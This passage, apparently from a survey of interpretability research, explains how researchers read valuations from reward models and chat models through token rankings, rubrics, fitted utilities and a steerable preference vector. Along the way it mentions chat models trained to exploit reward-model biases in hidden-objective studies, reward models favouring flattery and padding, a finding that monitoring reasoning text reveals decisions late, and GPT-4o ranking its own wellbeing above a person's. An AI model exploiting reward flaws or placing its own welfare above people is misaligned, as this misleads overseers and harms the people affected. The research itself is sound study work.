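The model's plan was harder to read than the Sokoban agent's. Before the model reasoned, a probe predicted its next move 41.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and its next five moves exactly 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1%. After reasoning, accuracy on the next move rose to 66.5%, but longer sequences became harder to predict and the reconstructed maps became less accurate. Replacing activations at one layer, where the probes read them, did not change the model's moves. Edits had an effect only when the researchers made them at every layer at once, and only at the text of the grid or just before the answer.

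### Acting against its own map

A study from October 2026, *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, tried to measure how far the same model's moves depart from what it represents. The model had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal on a 9 by 9 grid. The researchers used probes to estimate where the model represented itself as being, and whether it represented the key as collected and the door as open. They took the value of each state, g, from their probe fitted to the model's own moves. The gap for a move a is then

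gap = max E[g(state after a′)] − E[g(state after a)]

The maximum is over the four possible moves a′, and E is the average over the states that are possible given the probes' outputs. If the best move leads to an average value of 3.0 and the model's move to 2.6, the gap is 0.4.

Across 3,194 decisions, the average gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it. The probe's accuracy at reading the model's position also fell, from 34.8% to 13.1%. Reasoning therefore seems to make the moves more consistent with the model's inferred preferences without making its map clearer.

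The weak point is g, which predicted the model's move on new states only 29.2% of the time before reasoning and 45.2% after. Because g mispredicts more than half of the model's choices, some of the apparent gap must be error in the values. In three cases the study describes, the model's output correctly stated that a wall blocked its way, but the model moved into the wall anyway. This is more direct evidence that the model can act against what it represents.

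The written reasoning influenced the moves far more than the activations the researchers edited did. The researchers stopped the model partway through its reasoning and added a sentence stating that its second-choice move was correct. If the model had given its eventual move a probability below 70%, it switched every time. Even at 95% or above, it switched 62.5% of the time. Steering the activations towards a chosen move worked in 3.6% of cases, the same as adding a random vector.

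However, the text does not contain the whole decision. The researchers also forced the model to answer at many points in its reasoning to see which move it favoured. Its preference typically settled about halfway through. When the text stated a choice, the preference had almost always settled first, typically 523 tokens (words or pieces of words) earlier. Someone who monitored only the text would therefore learn of the decision late. The failed edits show that researchers have not yet found where in the network the model makes the decision.

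## Reward models: ranking every one-word answer

In CoinRun and Sokoban, a programmer wrote the reward, so researchers could check what they found in the agent against a known rule. Nobody can write such a rule for good conversation, so developers train a *reward model*, a network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer, and use its scores as the reward when they train a chat model. Researchers then have to study the reward model to find out what it rewards. They can test every very short answer, because a language model has a finite vocabulary.

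### From comparisons to scores

A reward model usually starts as an ordinary language model, whose last layer produces one number for every token it could write next. As *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* explains, developers replace that layer with one that produces a single number, the score. They then have people pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, and adjust the model's weights until the preferred answers tend to score higher.

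The adjustment uses the Bradley-Terry formula, which Brown and Young also used for their maze agents' choices. Here it gives the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B, P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the scores. Training minimises −ln P for the answer the person picked. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, A has a 73% chance of being preferred. If the person picked A, the loss is 0.31 and training widens the gap a little. If the person picked B, the loss is 1.31 and training narrows the gap by almost three times as much. When 73 out of every 100 people pick A, these changes cancel out and the gap stays at 1.

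Only the gap matters. Adding 10 to both scores changes no prediction, so a score of −5 doesn't mean that an answer is bad.

### What the scores do to a chat model

A reward model never acts. It grades answers, and the chat model is the agent that the grades train. During that training, developers usually also penalise the chat model for moving too far from the model it started as. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the result that this training approximates:

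new probability = starting probability × e^(β × score) / Z

Here β sets the weight of the scores relative to the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the starting model answers "Love" 20% of the time and "Freedom" 10% of the time, their scores are 1 and 2, and β is 1. After training, "Freedom" is 1.36 times as likely as "Love". Suppose also that a fragment of computer code scores 10, but the starting model would write it only once in a billion answers. After training, the fragment is still about 33,000 times less likely than "Freedom". The answer a reward model scores highest can therefore be one that the chat model almost never gives.

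Evidence also suggests that the scores can fail to change a chat model's opinions. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked the positions that small chat models took on topics such as immigration during training. The biggest changes came in the first stage, when the models learned to copy example answers. One set of examples raised a model's average probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 38 percentage points. The researchers later built 9,453 pairs of opposing answers and trained on them with PPO, the standard method that uses a reward model. Supportive answers on immigration changed by 0 points when the preferred answers were supportive and fell by 2 points when they were opposed.

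Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the penalty, and a weaker penalty did allow larger shifts. The effect also varied by topic. With an ordinary preference dataset, PPO raised supportive answers on climate change by 20 points. A reward model's highest-scoring answers therefore show what developers pushed a chat model towards, which may not be what the chat model learned to say. A model can also give the rewarded answer without valuing it, just as an agent in CoinRun can reach the coin without valuing the coin.

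### Scoring the whole vocabulary

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) studied ten open reward models that ranked highly on the public leaderboard RewardBench. The models have 2 to 27 billion weights, and each started from a language model in Google's Gemma 2 or Meta's Llama 3 family. The researchers had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens and Llama's has about 128,000.

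This search tries every possible one-token answer, so unlike activation maximisation, it can't miss the highest score. But many of those tokens are word fragments, emoji or pieces of code, which would rarely have appeared as answers in the comparisons people made.

A form of "love" came top in eight of the ten models. The other two put "LIFE" and "freedom" first. Further down, the lists differed more, even for two models that the same developer had trained on the same preference data:

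| | Model based on Gemma | Model based on Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Among the highest scores | love, felicity, sonder, wonder, hope | freedom, love, life, connection, imagination |
| Among the lowest scores | words for rape and murder, slurs, "Hitler" | mostly fragments of computer code |

The writer John Koenig coined "sonder" in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. The researchers suggest that the Gemma model's lowest scores come mainly from training it to penalise harmful answers, and the Llama model's from training it to penalise unhelpful ones. Another Llama model ranked "subjective" third, and its top twenty included the programming term "InterruptedException", which is hard to interpret as a view about the greatest thing ever.

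### Is a high score a valuation?

A word can score well because the reward model rates what it names highly, or because the word is a safe reply to almost anything. Asking for the worst thing ever helps separate these explanations. With that prompt, negative words generally scored higher than positive ones, as they should. But many tokens scored badly on both questions, and a few scored well on both, including "sonder", "depends" and "impossible".

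The question's wording also affected how finely the models distinguished between words. When the question was about the greatest thing, eight of the ten models separated mildly from strongly positive words more sharply than mildly from strongly negative ones. When it was about the worst thing, the pattern reversed on average, though only five models showed the reversal individually. Christian and colleagues compare this to how people pay more attention to an option's good points when choosing and to its bad points when rejecting. They suggest that asking raters only which answer is better may leave reward models less sensitive to differences among bad answers.

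Common words tended to score higher than rare ones in eight of the ten models for "greatest", all ten for "best" and seven for "worst". Positive words are also more common in English, so the researchers repeated the analysis controlling for how positive each word was. The effect remained in five models for "greatest", two for "best" and eight for "worst", so the evidence for a frequency bias is fairly weak for the positive questions and much stronger for the negative one. Such a bias could come from the underlying language model, since common words appear often in text and training to predict text rewards assigning them high probability.

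Some of the lowest scores went to terms for groups of people, including Black people and gay people. The researchers suggest that such terms appear disproportionately in the abusive answers that raters reject, so the model learns to penalise the terms themselves. They did not test this, but one of their results fits it. When they searched one model for the lowest-scoring short strings, a term for Jewish people appeared among the results both when the question asked for the greatest thing and when it asked for the worst. A model that rated the group as bad should have scored the term highly as an answer to the second question. The low score on both looks more like a penalty for mentioning the group at all, and that penalty could still lead a chat model to avoid talking about the group.

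### Against human rankings

The researchers also compared the reward models' rankings with those from EloEverything, a website where visitors see two things, people or concepts and choose which they rank higher. The site had about 1.8 million choices from 12,515 users, covering some 7,500 items. The researchers used the reward models to score the same items as answers to "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?"

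Kendall's τ measures agreement between two rankings as the share of pairs of items they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ between reward models was 0.55, so they ordered roughly 78% of pairs the same way. Between the models and the human ranking it was 0.29, or roughly 65% of pairs. The top-ranked answer was "Unconditional love" for five models, "Sports bra" for one and the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* for another.

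| Item | Human rank | Average rank across the reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Universe | 1 | 320 |
| Human sexual activity | 45 | 5,913 |
| Technology | 48 | 634 |
| Electronics | 78 | 3,966 |
| Black people | 203 | 6,591 |

The website's users are volunteers and don't represent any population. They also saw pictures and answered a vaguer question, so the set-up could explain some of the disagreement. That seems plausible for the gap on "Universe", but much less so for the gap on "Black people". The users also ranked the Holocaust last, while most models placed it well above the bottom.

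### Longer answers

There are too many possible ten-token answers to score them all, so for longer strings the researchers used Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a method first developed to find text that makes chat models ignore their safety training. It starts from a filler string, such as a row of x's, and repeatedly swaps tokens, using the slope of the score to suggest which ones. This is similar to activation maximisation, except that each step has to produce real tokens.

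The results partly matched the one-word lists, with love and life near the top and pieces of code at the bottom. They also exposed a weakness that hadn't shown up with single tokens. In the small Gemma-based model, one form of "LOVE" scored 4.56 as the greatest thing ever, but the search found that `**LIFE.`, where the asterisks are the usual code for bold type, scored 9.45. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap that large predicts that more than 99% of people would prefer the second answer. That can't be right, so the model's scores are badly miscalibrated on answers like these. One of the highest-scoring long answers about the worst thing ever ended with "This famous response WINS!"

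### Why one model says love and another says freedom

In the 2025 results, a reward model's scores seemed to depend partly on its base model, the language model it was built from. Across the ten reward models, whether two models shared a base explained about 27% of the variation in how much their token rankings differed. In their 2026 study, Christian and colleagues looked for the source of these differences.

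They first measured the apparent "love versus freedom" split using psychologists' word lists for *agency*, meaning individual goals and abilities, and *communion*, meaning relationships with others. The team gave ten leading reward models 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. On the positive questions, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. Both differences reversed on the negative questions, which makes it much more likely that they reflect valuations and not just a general preference for certain words. The effect was medium-sized, with group averages about 0.4 standard deviations apart.

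Another word list, for moral concerns, shows why the reversal matters. Llama-based models ranked words about authority higher than Gemma-based models did for both the best thing and the worst thing, so the difference doesn't show that they value authority more.

These reward models came from different developers and differed in more than their base, so the team tested the base models directly, measuring how likely Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B were to give each agency or communion noun as the answer. The same pattern appeared both in the versions tuned to follow instructions and in the earlier versions trained only to predict text, so the difference existed before anyone trained a reward model.

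The team also asked what reward would turn one base model into the other. Rearranging the formula for the trained chat model shows that this reward depends on ln(q/p), where p is the probability the first model gives a token and q the probability the second gives it. Used directly, this produces nonsense, because a token that goes from one chance in a trillion to one in a hundred million gets an enormous score although neither model would ever write it. The researchers therefore weighted the ratio by how likely the token was on average:

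score = ½(p + q) × (ln q − ln p)

If Gemma gives "Love" a probability of 0.6 and Llama gives it 0.1, the score is 0.35 × (−1.79), or about −0.63. The trillion-to-one token scores almost zero. As a check, the team trained a copy of Gemma to favour ten words about authority, and this measure recovered the change.

When they applied it to the real models, going from Gemma to Llama, "Freedom" scored highest among the more than 85,000 shared tokens, and "Love" scored second lowest, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama models of different sizes, and the gap generally grew as the models got larger.

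### Training on the same data from different starts

The strongest evidence comes from two reward models that the team trained, one starting from Llama and one from Gemma, with the same 77,000 comparisons and training settings. Every 1,000 steps, they saved each model and used it to score its whole vocabulary as answers to the original question about the greatest thing ever.

The gap in agency and communion was widest at the start of training, narrowed over about the first 4,000 steps, and stayed roughly constant for the remaining two thirds. The words whose scores changed most were the ones the hypothesis predicts. The Gemma model's scores rose for agency words such as "choice", and the Llama model's rose for communion words such as "families".

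The team repeated this with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from a second dataset. The source of the data made little difference, but more data shrank the gap, and it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to largely remove it. However, a reward model built on Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, leaned even further towards communion than Gemma's, and its gap with the others persisted at the largest amount of data. Two reward models from another group still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, though that group's training method was designed to preserve the base model's abilities and may have preserved its leanings too.

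In most of the earlier cases, researchers located a valuation inside a network but could only guess how it arose. Here the researchers changed one part of the network's history, the base model, and the valuation changed too. This is the clearest case so far of tracing where a valuation came from, which is one way to answer why a network has it. The experiment doesn't explain why Llama leaned towards freedom, because changing the base model changed the training text, design and vocabulary all at once. The results from the training runs also come from a single question with one-word answers, so it is less certain how much the inherited difference would affect the scoring of whole paragraphs.

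The inheritance matters for chat models because a base model can influence the result in two ways. It supplies the starting probabilities in the formula, and if developers build the reward model on the same base model, it also biases the scores.

### Rewriting answers to explain a score

Ranking one-word answers gives an overall picture of a reward model but doesn't explain why it scored one particular paragraph higher than another. One way to find out is to change the paragraph and score it again.

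Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, start from a pair of answers that the reward model has compared. They ask GPT-4o, a chat model, to make the winning answer worse or the losing answer better along each of 15 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and harmlessness. An attribute probably mattered more if the rewrite reverses the preference than if it doesn't. The method found a reversing rewrite for each answer in 69% and 80% of test comparisons on two datasets of short answers, and in 33% on a dataset of long ones. Neither of two simpler rewriting methods exceeded 26%.

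Its most useful result concerns two small reward models that differed only in their training data. Given a pair of answers, both models preferred the one that withheld information about the owner of a phone number, but for different reasons. Making that answer less assertive or less relevant reversed one model's preference. The other model's preference reversed only when the rewrite made the answer less sensitive or less informative.

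However, a rewrite rarely changes only one thing. In an example from *RATE* (2024), a language model rewrites a favourable film review as a hostile one, then makes it favourable again. The original complained that the plot was a jumble, but the final version calls it "a masterful blend of narratives". If the final version scores higher than the original, the reason could be its enthusiasm or its smoother prose. *RATE* corrects for this by comparing the first rewrite with the second. Both have passed through the language model, so much of the accidental polish should cancel out.

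*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests explanations in both directions. If an answer won because it gave numbered steps, adding numbered steps to the losing answer should raise its score, and removing them from the winner should lower the winner's. When GPT-4o picked explanations from Jiang and colleagues' fixed list of attributes, only 19% to 23% passed both checks. The researchers then trained a language model to write explanations, rewarding it for those that passed. This raised the pass rate to 38% to 48%, so most explanations still failed at least one check.

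The method did find specific biases in one reward model, which favoured padding, repeating the user's own details and more formal language, such as "You may anticipate" in place of "You can expect". He and colleagues then trained the model on new pairs in which the worse answer contained one of these tricks. Its score on a test of resistance to such tricks rose from 70.2 to 78.7, but training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2, so most of the improvement did not depend on the explanations. On a second test of bias, the targeted data raised the score from 69.0 to 74.5, while ordinary data raised it only to 70.1.

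Biases like these are widespread. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five high-quality reward models and still found biases related to length, flattery and overconfidence. They also found new biases towards the styles of particular chat models and towards answers in a particular position. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also identifies a bias related to the number of paragraphs. Researchers have trained chat models to exploit such biases, to test whether people could uncover the models' hidden objectives.

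### Features inside the reward model

Sparse autoencoders, which failed to separate the objects in Heist, worked better on a reward model with about 7 billion weights. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* describes training them on six of the model's layers, with 32,000 features each. The researcher estimated each feature's effect on the score using integrated gradients, the method Hilton and colleagues used on CoinRun. He or she then removed the 300 most important features one at a time to measure their real effects.

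Features for web addresses and for "I don't know" lowered the reward model's score. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised it, as did telling the user "You're right" and admitting a mistake. Removing the relevant features reduced these effects but usually didn't eliminate them, so other parts of the network must contribute.

A reader traced the network's penalty for web addresses to the training data. In 940 comparisons only the rejected answer contained one, while in 199 only the preferred answer did. A Bradley-Terry model that used only the presence of a web address would fit those counts best with a penalty of ln(940/199), or about 1.55 points. This explanation is simpler than the one for love and freedom, and anyone with the data can check it. But the network's input includes much more than web addresses, and the same reader pointed out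 that it might score realistic answers more sensibly than the researcher's invented ones.

Another reader asked whether using the features was better than reading high-scoring answers, guessing what they had in common, and editing them to test the guess. The researcher replied that the features show when an edit has accidentally changed something else that affects the score. That would help with the problem *RATE* addresses, but the study didn't compare the two approaches.

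Later work uses the same kind of feature in other ways. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds the autoencoder into the reward model, so that each score can be traced to a few features. *SAFER* (2025) looks for safety-related features and tests them by using them to corrupt or clean the training data.

### Searching for a written rubric

OpenAI has tried to describe a whole reward model in words. In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) search for a rubric, a written list of grading criteria, that makes a language model judge reproduce the reward model's preferences. For each pair of answers, they penalize the rubric if the judge's predicted probabilities differ from the reward model's. If the reward model gives the first answer a 90% chance of winning and the judge gives it 60%, the penalty is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4),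 or about 0.23. The penalty is zero when the two agree. They use reinforcement learning to train another language model to write rubrics with low penalties.

The team applied this to two reward models, one trained on the preferences of people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users and the other on those of experts who knew OpenAI's policies well. The rubric for the first put concrete results ahead of accuracy, describing them as "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". It also favoured accepting the user's premise and answering confidently. The second rubric favoured direct answers, short refusals and not inventing details. The two groups also saw different prompts and answers, which may explain some of the difference.

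For the ordinary users, the judge's choices matched the reward model's on about 76% of new pairs. Rubrics fitted to the users' raw choices reached only about 64%, probably because individual choices are noisy and the reward model averages over them. The 76% is hard to interpret by itself, since a capable judge with no rubric would also match the reward model on many pairs. A rubric can also predict the reward model's choices without describing what they are based on. For example, if confident answers are usually longer, a rubric that favors confidence will predict the choices of a network that responds only to length.

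Rewrites that change confidence but keep length fixed could settle such cases. Sodhi and colleagues propose a more demanding test: edit a criterion in the rubric, train a chat model against the edited version and see whether the intended behaviour changes. A third reward model, trained on people's judgements of web pages, shows why that could be worth doing. Its rubric gave most weight to content, layout and typography, and the model preferred a good-looking page whose buttons did not work.

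## Chat models: a direction that predicts and changes their choices

Researchers can study what a chat model itself prefers, rather than what a reward model pushed it towards, by offering it pairs of options and recording which ones it picks. If its choices are consistent, they can fit utilities to them, as Brown and Young did for their maze agents, and then look for activations in the network that track those utilities.

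### Turning choices into utilities

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 chat models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The outcomes came from a set of 500 short descriptions, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and the models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question 20 times, ten times with the outcomes in each order, and recorded how often the model picked each outcome.

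They then fitted a utility to each outcome with a Thurstonian model, which assumes that an outcome's value varies a little each time the model considers it. Outcome x has an average value μₓ and a variance σₓ², and the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. The formula serves the same purpose as the Bradley-Terry formula for reward models, but it also lets the model's uncertainty vary between outcomes.

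Suppose three outcomes each have a variance of 0.5, so that the denominator is 1. If the model picks the kayak over $10 in 14 of 20 answers, or 70%, the kayak's utility must be 0.52 higher, because Φ(0.52) is about 0.70. If it picks the fall in poverty over the kayak in 17 of 20 answers, or 85%, the gap must be 1.04. With $10 set at zero, the kayak has a utility of 0.52 and the fall in poverty 1.56, so the model should pick the fall in poverty over $10 about 94% of the time. If it does so in 19 of 20 answers, a single scale describes all three choices well. If it instead picks the $10 in 12 of 20 answers, its preferences are circular and no three utilities can fit them.

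The quality of the fit therefore tests whether a model has a consistent ranking. For GPT-4o, Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities predicted 92.0% of the comparisons left out of the fitting, compared with 50.3% for a program that answered at random. More capable models generally fitted better, and in the largest ones fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a circle. More capable models also had utilities more similar to one another's. The researchers suspect this is because the models learned from much of the same text.

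They found some of the rankings disturbing. GPT-4o valued one life in Japan as much as roughly ten in the United States, and it ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. To compare countries, they asked about different numbers of lives and fitted a curve for each country, U(N) = a ln N + b, where U(N) is the value the model places on N lives. If a = 1 for two countries and b is 2.3 higher for one of them, one life there is worth ten in the other, since ln 10 is about 2.3.

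### How much depends on the question

When models have no clear preference, they often favour one letter. GPT-4o tended to answer "A", and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this habit as expressing indifference. Each outcome is labelled "A" in half of the 20 answers, so a model that always answers "A" picks each one ten times, and the fit gives the two equal utilities. Averaging over both orders did make the utilities more accurate, but this doesn't show that the habit expresses indifference, because averaging would also have helped if the habit were a meaningless bias.

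In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) let a model answer that it was indifferent, and the ranking of countries did not replicate. This is a serious objection to the exchange rates. How often a model picks an option measures how consistent the choice is, not how strong the preference is. Someone who slightly prefers tea to coffee may pick tea every time, and a curve fitted to those choices would make the preference look strong.

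Khan and colleagues also gave five models questions from international opinion surveys and changed only the format, either by reversing the answer scale or by asking for the full text of an answer instead of its number. The models' answers often shifted by more than the typical difference between people's answers in different countries.

In their own earlier checks, Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions into six other languages, added typing errors, changed the wording and the option labels, and placed the questions after long passages of code. The utilities of GPT-4o and its smaller version stayed much the same. The two sets of results are compatible, because all these variations still forced the model to choose. GPT-4o seems to have a stable ranking when it must choose, but it may not have a preference worth acting on when it can decline.

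A model may have preferences even if its choices depend on the format of the question. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) points out that people's moral judgements also shift with the order and wording of the scenarios. A single ranking may still be too simple a summary. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) finds that a mixture of several rankings predicts models' choices better than one does. Its questions covered jokes and moral dilemmas, but also facts such as populations and the half-lives of isotopes. Researchers can fit a scale to answers about populations too, so a good fit shows only that the model ranks things consistently, not that the ranking is a preference.

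### Do the utilities predict anything else?

Mazeika and colleagues also asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting from a museum they would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. This is some evidence that the utilities apply beyond forced choices, though the models were still only answering questions about their preferences.

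Zhou and Ackerman (2026, *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*) tested whether models do better work when it would bring about an outcome they prefer. They fitted utilities to seven models' choices among policies and among lives saved in different groups, and the utilities predicted 94.4% of new choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports and to translate from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Other language models judged the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake. Entries written for an outcome the model ranked highly won 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance.

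The models could have done better work, because entries written after a direct appeal for effort beat entries from the same prompt without it 76.8% of the time. The prize could also matter, since entries written for a plainly harmful cause beat entries with no cause only 40.5% of the time. The models' own rankings made no detectable difference. The rankings could still reflect real preferences, because developers train chat models to do good work whatever the stakes. A conscientious translator may likewise do equally good work for two charities and still prefer one of them.

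Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, found a closer match between what models say and what they do. They let three Claude models explore a virtual building with four rooms. One room held letters about topics the model had said it liked, and the other three held coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model. In some sessions the room with the liked topics cost the most coins to enter, and in others the room with the criticism paid the most. The models' stated preferences generally correlated with where they went, though more clearly in some models and conditions than others. On a separate wellbeing questionnaire, the models' answers changed when the researchers reworded the prompts without changing their meaning.

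### A probe for preferences

If a model has preferences, something in its activations should differ between the options it picks and those it rejects. Mazeika and colleagues found early signs of this. Linear probes could barely predict utilities from the activations of a model with 1 billion weights, but in a model with 70 billion, they did almost as well as the fitted utilities.

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) studied this more thoroughly in two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. Each model had to choose which of two tasks to carry out. The 6,000 tasks included real requests to ChatGPT, competition mathematics, harmful requests and requests that set one value against another.

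After fitting a utility to each task, the researchers showed the model one task at a time. They recorded its activations at the end of the prompt, just before it would begin to answer, and fitted a linear probe to 4,000 of the tasks:

predicted utility = w · x + b

Here x is the list of activations and w is the list of probe weights. Because w has one entry per activation, it is also a direction along which researchers can steer the model. The paper calls it the *preference vector*.

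On 1,000 new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.867 in Gemma and 0.943 in Qwen. To see whether the probe had merely learned which topics each model liked, the researchers refitted it for each of 14 topics, leaving out that topic's tasks and then testing it on them. The correlations fell only to 0.834 in Gemma and 0.872 in Qwen.

A probe can still predict choices by recognising what a task is. If a model usually prefers writing stories to filling in tables, a probe that detects storytelling will do well, even on a topic it hasn't seen. Gilg and colleagues therefore fitted the same kind of probe to a text encoder, a network that represents a text's content as a list of numbers. The chat models' probes predicted choices better than this baseline did, and the gap was larger on the left-out topics. The chat models' activations evidently contain useful information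 that the encoder's don't, but that information could be a richer description of the task rather than an evaluation of it.

### Representing a thing as good

A network might represent an ice cream as cold, which describes it, or as good, which evaluates it. Gilg and colleagues call a representation evaluative if it reflects how favourable something is to the model in its current situation. Two older studies show why a probe that detects a representation of "good" may not have found what the system itself favours.

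Wichers (2020), in *RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences*, trained an agent to collect apples in a small game with a simulated human. If the agent took too many, the human became angry and started taking apples back. The agent could scare the human away with an electric fence, but using it carried a penalty, so the agent benefited from knowing when the human was about to get angry. Wichers then trained a classifier to tell from the agent's activations whether the human was content. Given one content and one discontented moment, the classifier ranked them correctly 93% of the time, compared with 80% for a classifier that used the game image. When the agent lost nothing by angering the human, the classifier that used activations ranked them correctly only 79% of the time.

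This agent represented the human's preferences because it needed to protect its apples from the human. Training did not reward the human's contentment in itself. Someone who found the same signal without knowing about the apples might have concluded that the agent cared about people.

Freire, Tan and Emmons (2023), in *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings*, found a similar direction in a system that makes no choices. They used an OpenAI text encoder and pairs of everyday situations, such as buying a toothbrush with soft bristles and buying one that hurts the gums. They looked for the single direction along which the encoder's outputs for such pairs varied most, and used human judgements only to decide which end was the pleasant one. That direction correctly predicted which situation was more pleasant in 73.7% of new pairs. The encoder had learned from human writing what people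 find pleasant, but it had no preferences of its own about the situations.

So a probe can find a representation of what someone else values. To rule this out, researchers need to change the model's own preferences while keeping the options the same, then check whether the probe's output changes to match.

### Changing the persona

A chat model normally answers as a helpful assistant, but a prompt can give it a different character, or *persona*. Gilg and colleagues used such prompts to change a model's preferences without retraining it. One persona, named Damien Kross, took pleasure in cruelty and found constructive tasks disgusting.

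They took 500 harmful requests and paired each with a harmless one on the same topic. For every request, they supplied a compliant answer as if the model had written it, and applied the preference vector at the end of that answer. They did the same with a probe on the text encoder. The table gives the average score for harmful requests minus the average score for harmless ones in Gemma.

| | Ordinary assistant | Evil persona |
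|---|---|---|
| Preference vector | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Text-encoder probe | −3.23 | −1.01 |

For the assistant, harmless tasks scored higher than harmful ones on the preference vector, and for the evil persona the order reversed. The encoder's probe shifted in the same direction, about two thirds of the way to zero, but didn't change sign. The tasks and answers were identical for both personas, so a fixed description of them couldn't have produced the reversal.

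The gap between harmful and harmless tasks reversed cleanly only in Gemma, and only at the end of the supplied answer. It didn't reverse there in Qwen. At the end of the user's message, where the researchers had fitted Gemma's probe, the gap shrank in both models but didn't reverse. The encoder also isn't a purely descriptive baseline, because its probe did reverse in a different test, which compared true and false statements when a prompt told the model to lie.

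Milder changes gave more consistent results. Telling a model "you adore cheese", or that it hated cheese, changed which tasks it chose, and the probe's scores for tasks about cheese closely tracked those changes, with a correlation of about 0.95. The researchers also wrote ten-sentence biographies and varied only the sentence about the character's interests, so that the character either loved or disliked a subject. Out of 50 tasks, the one that matched the subject had the largest increase in probe score from the "dislike" version to the "love" version in 36 of 40 comparisons in Gemma and 26 of 28 in Qwen.

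These tests show that the readout follows the preferences of whichever character the model is playing. But a model playing a cheese-lover has to represent what the cheese-lover likes, much as Wichers's agent had to represent what the human wanted, so the tests don't establish whether the representation also determines what the model chooses.

### Steering the choice

To test this, Gilg and colleagues added the preference vector to Gemma's activations on the words of one task and subtracted it on the words of the other. They did this at layer 23, using 150 pairs of tasks in both orders. At the strongest setting, where the added vector was 6% of the usual size of the activations, Gemma chose the task with the added vector about 99% of the time. When they reversed the signs, it chose that task about 1% of the time. A random vector of the same size had no effect.

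The vector changed Gemma's choices even when one task was harmful and the other harmless. Changing the activations for just one task had a weaker effect. When both tasks were harmless, subtracting the vector reliably steered Gemma away from a task, but adding it steered Gemma toward one only slightly, perhaps because Gemma already rated most harmless tasks highly.

In Gemma, the preference vector predicts the model's choices and also passes the intervention test, which the maze probe in *Represented but Not Used* failed. The Gemma researchers chose the 6% limit after seeing the results, so the exact figures are exploratory, but an effect this large doesn't depend on that choice.

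It is less certain that the vector works by making a task seem better. It might instead mark a task as the one to pick, or draw attention to it. Gilg and colleagues argue against one such explanation, that the vector makes the model follow its persona's instructions more closely. If it did, adding it to a harmless task should still have pushed the evil persona towards the harmful one, but the persona chose the harmless task. They acknowledge that this doesn't rule out every explanation based on attention or following instructions.

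### Where the evidence runs out

Steering worked much less well in Qwen than in Gemma, even though the probe predicted Qwen's utilities better (correlations of 0.946 and 0.874 at the relevant layers). At a similar strength, reversing the push changed the chance of choosing the steered task by 94 percentage points in Gemma and by at most 6 in Qwen. Pushes up to 40 times stronger did little to increase the effect in Qwen. This was a pilot with only ten pairs of tasks, and Qwen sends each token through only some of its parts, which may make it harder to steer with a single vector. Still, this is another case in which accurate prediction did not guarantee control.

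Even in Gemma, the choice doesn't depend on this one direction. When the researchers removed it from the activations, Gemma still made the same choice in 98% to 99% of pairs. Removing a random direction changed more choices. The network must have other ways to reach the same decision, as the CoinRun agent had other ways to detect buzzsaws. Adding a strong signal can override the usual process without showing how the network normally chooses.

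The preference vector is one of several directions that predict preferences. When Gilg and colleagues removed it and fitted a new probe to what remained, the new probe predicted the utilities of similar tasks almost as well, and they could repeat this several times. The replacements did much worse on topics left out of the fitting, which is a good reason to favour the original. But the second direction was nearly as good as the first at following the changes that personas caused, with a typical correlation of 0.55, against 0.58 for the first.

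In a further experiment, the researchers showed Gemma the same two tasks in the opposite order, copied its activations at the end of that prompt, and pasted them into the original run. This reversed the choice in about 84% of one set of trials. When they replaced both tasks with unrelated ones before pasting, the choice still reversed in about 31%. Part of what the model stores at that point therefore seems to be the position of the chosen task, such as "the second option", regardless of what the task is. A probe at the same place in a two-option prompt could pick up this position, and researchers could mistake it for a valuation. Gilg and colleagues avoided this problem by fitting their probe to prompts with only one task.

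### Emotion concepts

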